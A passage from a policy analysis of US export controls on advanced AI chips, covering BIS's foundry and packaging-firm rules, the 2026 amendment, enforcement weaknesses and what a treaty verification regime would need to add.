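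Judging by BIS's own paperwork estimate, the companies have little to do. BIS expected 1,704 extra submissions, taking 385 hours in all, or about 14 minutes each. That is too little time to count a store of rejects or properly compare two plants' wafer lists. BIS also expected 375 more licence applications a year.

The agency has gone further with memory. Its licence exception for HBM includes the 1% limit on discrepancies, so the agency already accepts that, for this one component, a packaging firm's written statement may not be enough.

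### Objections and enforcement

In comments on the controls that BIS introduced in October 2022, chip companies often asked for detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip was below the performance thresholds. BIS presented the transistor limits and the lists of trusted firms as its answer. The American chipmakers' association, SIA (2025), still had concerns, and one part of its March 2025 comments raised questions about specific foundry provisions.

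Besides the missing year, Note 1 contains a paragraph that seems to be the wrong way round. Read literally, it means foundries should presume that packages with *fewer* than 30 billion transistors are controlled AI chips. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that packages *above* the limit are presumed to be controlled, which is the only reading that makes sense. The February reprint repeated the error. Companies probably understood what BIS meant, but a similar error in a treaty could give a government an excuse to ignore the provision.

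The 2026 amendment has drawn complaints about lost business. 이 reports concern in South Korea that it will hurt Samsung's foundry and the country's packaging firms. Six of the 24 approved packaging firms are Korean, and their approved status has lost its main use for small designers in Singapore or Malaysia. Morrison Foerster expects the amendment to have major effects on a broad set of industries, and advises packaging firms to review their contracts and consider submitting comments. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the amendment took effect, so it has not yet responded to the comments.

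Enforcement has been a weak point too, and the possible fine against TSMC was still unsettled in 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that the amendment came amid worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions of intense congressional oversight.

Part of the weakness was in the law itself. BIS wrote the foundry rule intending that a chip caught by the presumption would need a licence for any destination. That requirement came from another January 2025 regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and for the next 18 months foundries could reasonably be unsure how much of the requirement still applied.

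The amendment formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, which BIS acknowledges was never enforced. It replaced the rule with licence requirements for specific destinations, namely the countries of concern and the five new ones. This settles the law but may narrow its reach. If a Taiwanese foundry sends an unproven die to a packaging plant in Japan, the presumption may matter less than it did under a worldwide requirement.

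BIS responds to doubts about enforcement mostly by warning other governments. It plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements and trade blacklisting. These threats might persuade a government to police its own companies, but they would not help BIS detect a missing wafer. It is also unclear how strongly BIS supports the amendment it must enforce. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

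### What a treaty would have to add

Governments could build on the US rule, because foundries already screen their customers and some packaging firms formally state what they build. The table shows the gap between those duties and the reconciliation an inspectorate would need.

| | The American rule | A treaty mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Chips counted | Those for authorized designers | Every die of a listed design, whoever designed it |
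| Packaging sites | A list of approved companies | A list of declared plants, warehouses and recyclers |
| Foundry's report | Quantity sold, each quarter | Wafer IDs and die sites, for each shipment |
| Packaging firm's report | Transistor count below a limit | Receipts, packages, rejects and stock |
| Comparison of the two | None | By the inspectorate, before dicing |
| Physical checks | Possible reviews by American officials | Regular counts and retests of rejects |

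The easiest change would be to end the exemption for approved designers. Foundries know what they ship to NVIDIA and invoice it, so they could report those wafers with little extra work. Requiring the packaging firm to confirm each delivery would also be fairly easy. Together, these two changes would reveal a wafer that disappeared in transit, or a customer whose wafers never reached a declared plant.

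They wouldn't catch the managers with the 896 dies, because those managers' books balance. To catch them, the packaging firm would also have to keep its rejects, and somebody would have to count and retest them. The US rule partly provides for such checks, since a company that applies to join either list must agree to let US officials visit and verify that it is complying with the export regulations. But BIS vetted and chose the first 24 packaging firms itself, and the 2025 rule does not require them to have signed the same agreement. A treaty would need to bind every plant and specify that inspectors may open the reject store.

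A list of companies is also too coarse for inspectors, who would need the address of every plant so that they could visit it and divide it into balance areas. Approval covers a whole company, and a firm like ASE runs many plants. A foundry that does its own packaging must do it outside China and the other embargoed countries, but the wording for approved packaging firms has no such condition. On a literal reading, an approved firm could package a chip at a plant in China and still make a valid attestation.

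Changing who runs the system would be much harder. A committee of American agencies decides which companies are on the lists and can remove them at any time. Other governments have accepted this because their foundries depend on American technology. They would be less willing to let American officials count every die in Taiwan or South Korea while nobody counted those at Intel's plants in the United States. A treaty body would need the same access in all member countries and a say in which plants and designs are on the lists.

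A treaty that included China would have to reverse the rule's treatment of Chinese packaging firms. BIS won't consider a packaging firm with a Chinese parent for the approved list, because it fears that Beijing could press the firm to give false information. Under such a treaty, plants belonging to SJ Semiconductor, JCET and Tongfu would be among the most important to declare. The fear of false information would still be just as reasonable, so inspectors would need to do their own counts at those plants instead of accepting attestations.

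The presumption would be worth keeping in a treaty, but with a different test for overcoming it. Currently, a foundry can ship once someone has attested to what the chip is. A treaty could bar the foundry from shipping more wafers of a listed design until the packaging plant had confirmed the last delivery and resolved any overdue discrepancies with inspectors. Missing paperwork would then stop production, so the foundry, the designer and the packaging firm would have a strong commercial reason to find a lost box quickly.
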